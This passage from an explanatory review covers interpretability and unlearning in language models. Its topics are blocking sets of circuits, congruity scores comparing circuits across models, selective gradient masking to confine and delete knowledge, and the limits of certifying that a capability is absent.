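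Deleting the whole union is not always necessary. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of parts without which no circuit is faithful. They prove that the smallest blocking set is the smallest group that contains at least one part of every faithful circuit. If the only circuits are {a, c} and {b, c}, removing c blocks both. The two one-part circuits in the earlier example have no part in common, so the smallest blocking set there is the whole union.

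The proof assumes that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Under that assumption, an engineer can remove the proposed set and test whether the remaining parts together form an unfaithful circuit. If they do, no smaller circuit among them can be faithful either, so the engineer does not have to list every circuit. Language models may violate the assumption. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name, so a circuit might work without such a head and fail with it.

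Blocking also guarantees less than safe removal requires. Hadad and colleagues count a circuit as faithful only if it matches the model on every input in the range, so a blocking set guarantees a mismatch on at least one input. Removing a dangerous ability requires the dangerous answer to disappear on all of them. If the aim is to erase knowledge, the union may still be the right target despite the damage, because cutting each circuit in one place leaves most of it in the weights, where further training might reconnect it.

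### Comparing algorithms instead of parts

Two circuits with different parts may carry out the same procedure. If they do, an auditor who wants to know how a system reaches its answers may not need to choose between them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a test for this that does not require describing the procedure first. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

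Nobody can list every such model, so they approximate the test as follows:

1. Take two models and a known circuit for the task in each.
2. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit. These changes should not affect how the model does the task, so every variant should implement the same interpretation as the original.
3. Compare two variants of one model with a variant of the other. Measure the distance between two variants by how well a linear transformation converts the internal representations of one into those of the other.
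4. Repeat this in both directions and calculate q, the share of comparisons in which a variant is at least as close to its own sibling as to the other model's variant.

The score, which they call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|

If the two models work the same way, siblings should be closer about half the time, which gives q = 0.5 and a congruity of 1. If siblings are always closer, q = 1 and the congruity is 0.

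Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose underlying programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, converted them into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Four programs sorted the list and two counted its entries. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how closely related two programs were.

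Sun and Toneva then turned to indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with the earlier work, apart from two unexpectedly high scores between individual GPT-2 and Pythia models, which Sun and Toneva cannot explain. If the method holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one.

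The method does not yet solve the problem of rival circuits, because it compares two models and needs a starting circuit for each. In the two-part example, an analyst who starts with the circuit containing only a would make variants by changing b, and one who starts with b would change a. The variants would differ even though they come from the same model. Sun and Toneva did not test whether the score stays the same when the starting circuit changes, which an auditor with two circuits would need to know.

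Even a reliable result would be of limited use for removing a behaviour. The circuit with only a and the circuit with only b plausibly carry out the same trivial algorithm, which is to supply the answer. Knowing this does not help an engineer who has deleted only one of them, because the other can still supply the answer.

### Choosing the location during training

All the methods so far start with a trained model. Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing in 2024 to control where a model stores what it learns during training. The developer masks some of the gradients, depending on the data, so that chosen examples update only a chosen part of the network. Oracle experiments on unlearning confine knowledge in a similar way to test other methods, but gradient routing does so to let the developer delete that part afterwards.

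Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The method has six steps:

1. Reserve part of every layer for the topic, in this case one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons.
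2. Divide the training text into examples labelled as on the topic, examples labelled as off it, and a third group to be treated as unlabelled.
3. On biology text, run the model and calculate the gradients as usual, but set the gradients of all the other weights to zero before updating. Only the reserved weights learn from this text.
4. On text labelled as off the topic, set the reserved weights to zero while the model runs, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
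5. On unlabelled text, train normally. This group contained 90% of the non-biology articles.
6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The version by Cloud and colleagues masks the gradients of activations, which also alters the gradients of earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues mask only the gradients of the weights. In their experiments, this did less harm to the knowledge the model was supposed to keep, and less of the target knowledge ended up in the other weights.

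The unlabelled group matters because no developer can label an entire training set correctly. To measure the effect of labelling mistakes, Shilov and colleagues trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

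Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights even without masking. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this effect, which they call absorption. The two-part example suggests one reason. Once a supplies the answer, the output is at its maximum and the gradient for b is zero, so training does not build a second route. Selective masking may therefore prevent some rival explanations from arising, which no analysis of a finished model can do.

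To test recovery in the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model with nothing removed.

| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Removing biology articles from the training data | 85 million tokens |
| Also removing medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
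| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Selective masking matched the stricter filter without discarding the neighbouring subjects. But its advantage over the weaker filter may come partly from the masked model being slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less thoroughly trained filtered model that had the same error on general text, the two models recovered at the same rate in the later stages.

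The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 5% or 6%, which would be a substantial expense for a frontier model. The developer also has to decide what to remove before training begins. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured prediction error on biology articles rather than dangerous capabilities. They expect that a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt. An advantage of the method is that a single training run yields two models, a complete one for trusted users and one without the reserved weights for everyone else.

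Separating knowledge can help even if the developer never deletes the reserved weights. Ordinary unlearning did less damage to knowledge of other subjects in the models that Wybitul and colleagues built with selective masking. Under two unlearning methods, the more separated models also lost less knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which are harder to protect because they are close to biology and the methods did nothing to preserve them. The results for RMU were unclear.

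*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. The procedure freezes the attention layers, the embeddings and the experts that process every token, and trains only the routers and the remaining experts. Hazardous text updates a few target experts, which the developer can later remove. With the target experts switched off, general text updates only the original experts, so the hazardous knowledge already in them should decay.

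Moving knowledge out of a trained model is harder than keeping it in one place from the start. The frozen parts keep whatever knowledge they already held, so removing the target experts would leave intact any second route through those parts. In work on unlearning, Suslik and colleagues showed that embeddings alone can make erased knowledge easier to relearn.

### Whether uniqueness is necessary

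Méloux and colleagues also consider whether the lack of a unique explanation matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help someone predict the model's behaviour, control it or make a decision. If two circuits do this equally well, there is no need to ask which is the true one. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

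There are good reasons for this view. An engineer who wants to steer a model needs only one place where steering works, and the existence of others does no harm. The demand for a single explanation may also come partly from people's preference for one coherent account over several incompatible ones. Méloux and colleagues add that a unique explanation may be unattainable in principle, because many questions about circuits are computationally intractable and the conditions that would guarantee uniqueness may be unrealistic. The mathematical argument by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion, although its assumptions are doubtful for large test sets.

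The comparison with physics is limited, though, because the two formulations of mechanics agree about every experiment, including interventions. The circuit with only a and the circuit with only b agree while both parts are active, but they give opposite predictions about the effect of removing a. Each describes the same system incompletely, and treating them as equally good explanations hides that the complete description contains both parts.

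The pragmatic view also works much better for showing that a model can do something, or that an engineer can control it from a certain place, than for certifying that it cannot do something. One working example is enough to show capability or control, but certifying that a capability is absent requires ruling out every route to it, including routes that are inactive on the test prompts. A circuit that predicts the model perfectly on those prompts provides no evidence about the inactive routes. This matters most for safety, because developers who say they have removed dangerous knowledge, or that their model has no hidden behaviour, are claiming that something is absent.

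A defender of the pragmatic view can correctly reply that proving absence does not require a list of routes. A verifier could prove directly, without identifying circuits, that the model never gives the dangerous answer for any input in a range. But such proofs currently cover small image networks and narrow ranges of input, and when the output is free text, it is not obvious how to define "the dangerous answer" precisely enough for a verifier. For a large language model, the available evidence is that varied prompts, attacks and retraining fail to bring the behaviour back. This evidence is stronger when the developer can compare the result with a model that never learned the knowledge, as Shilov and colleagues did.
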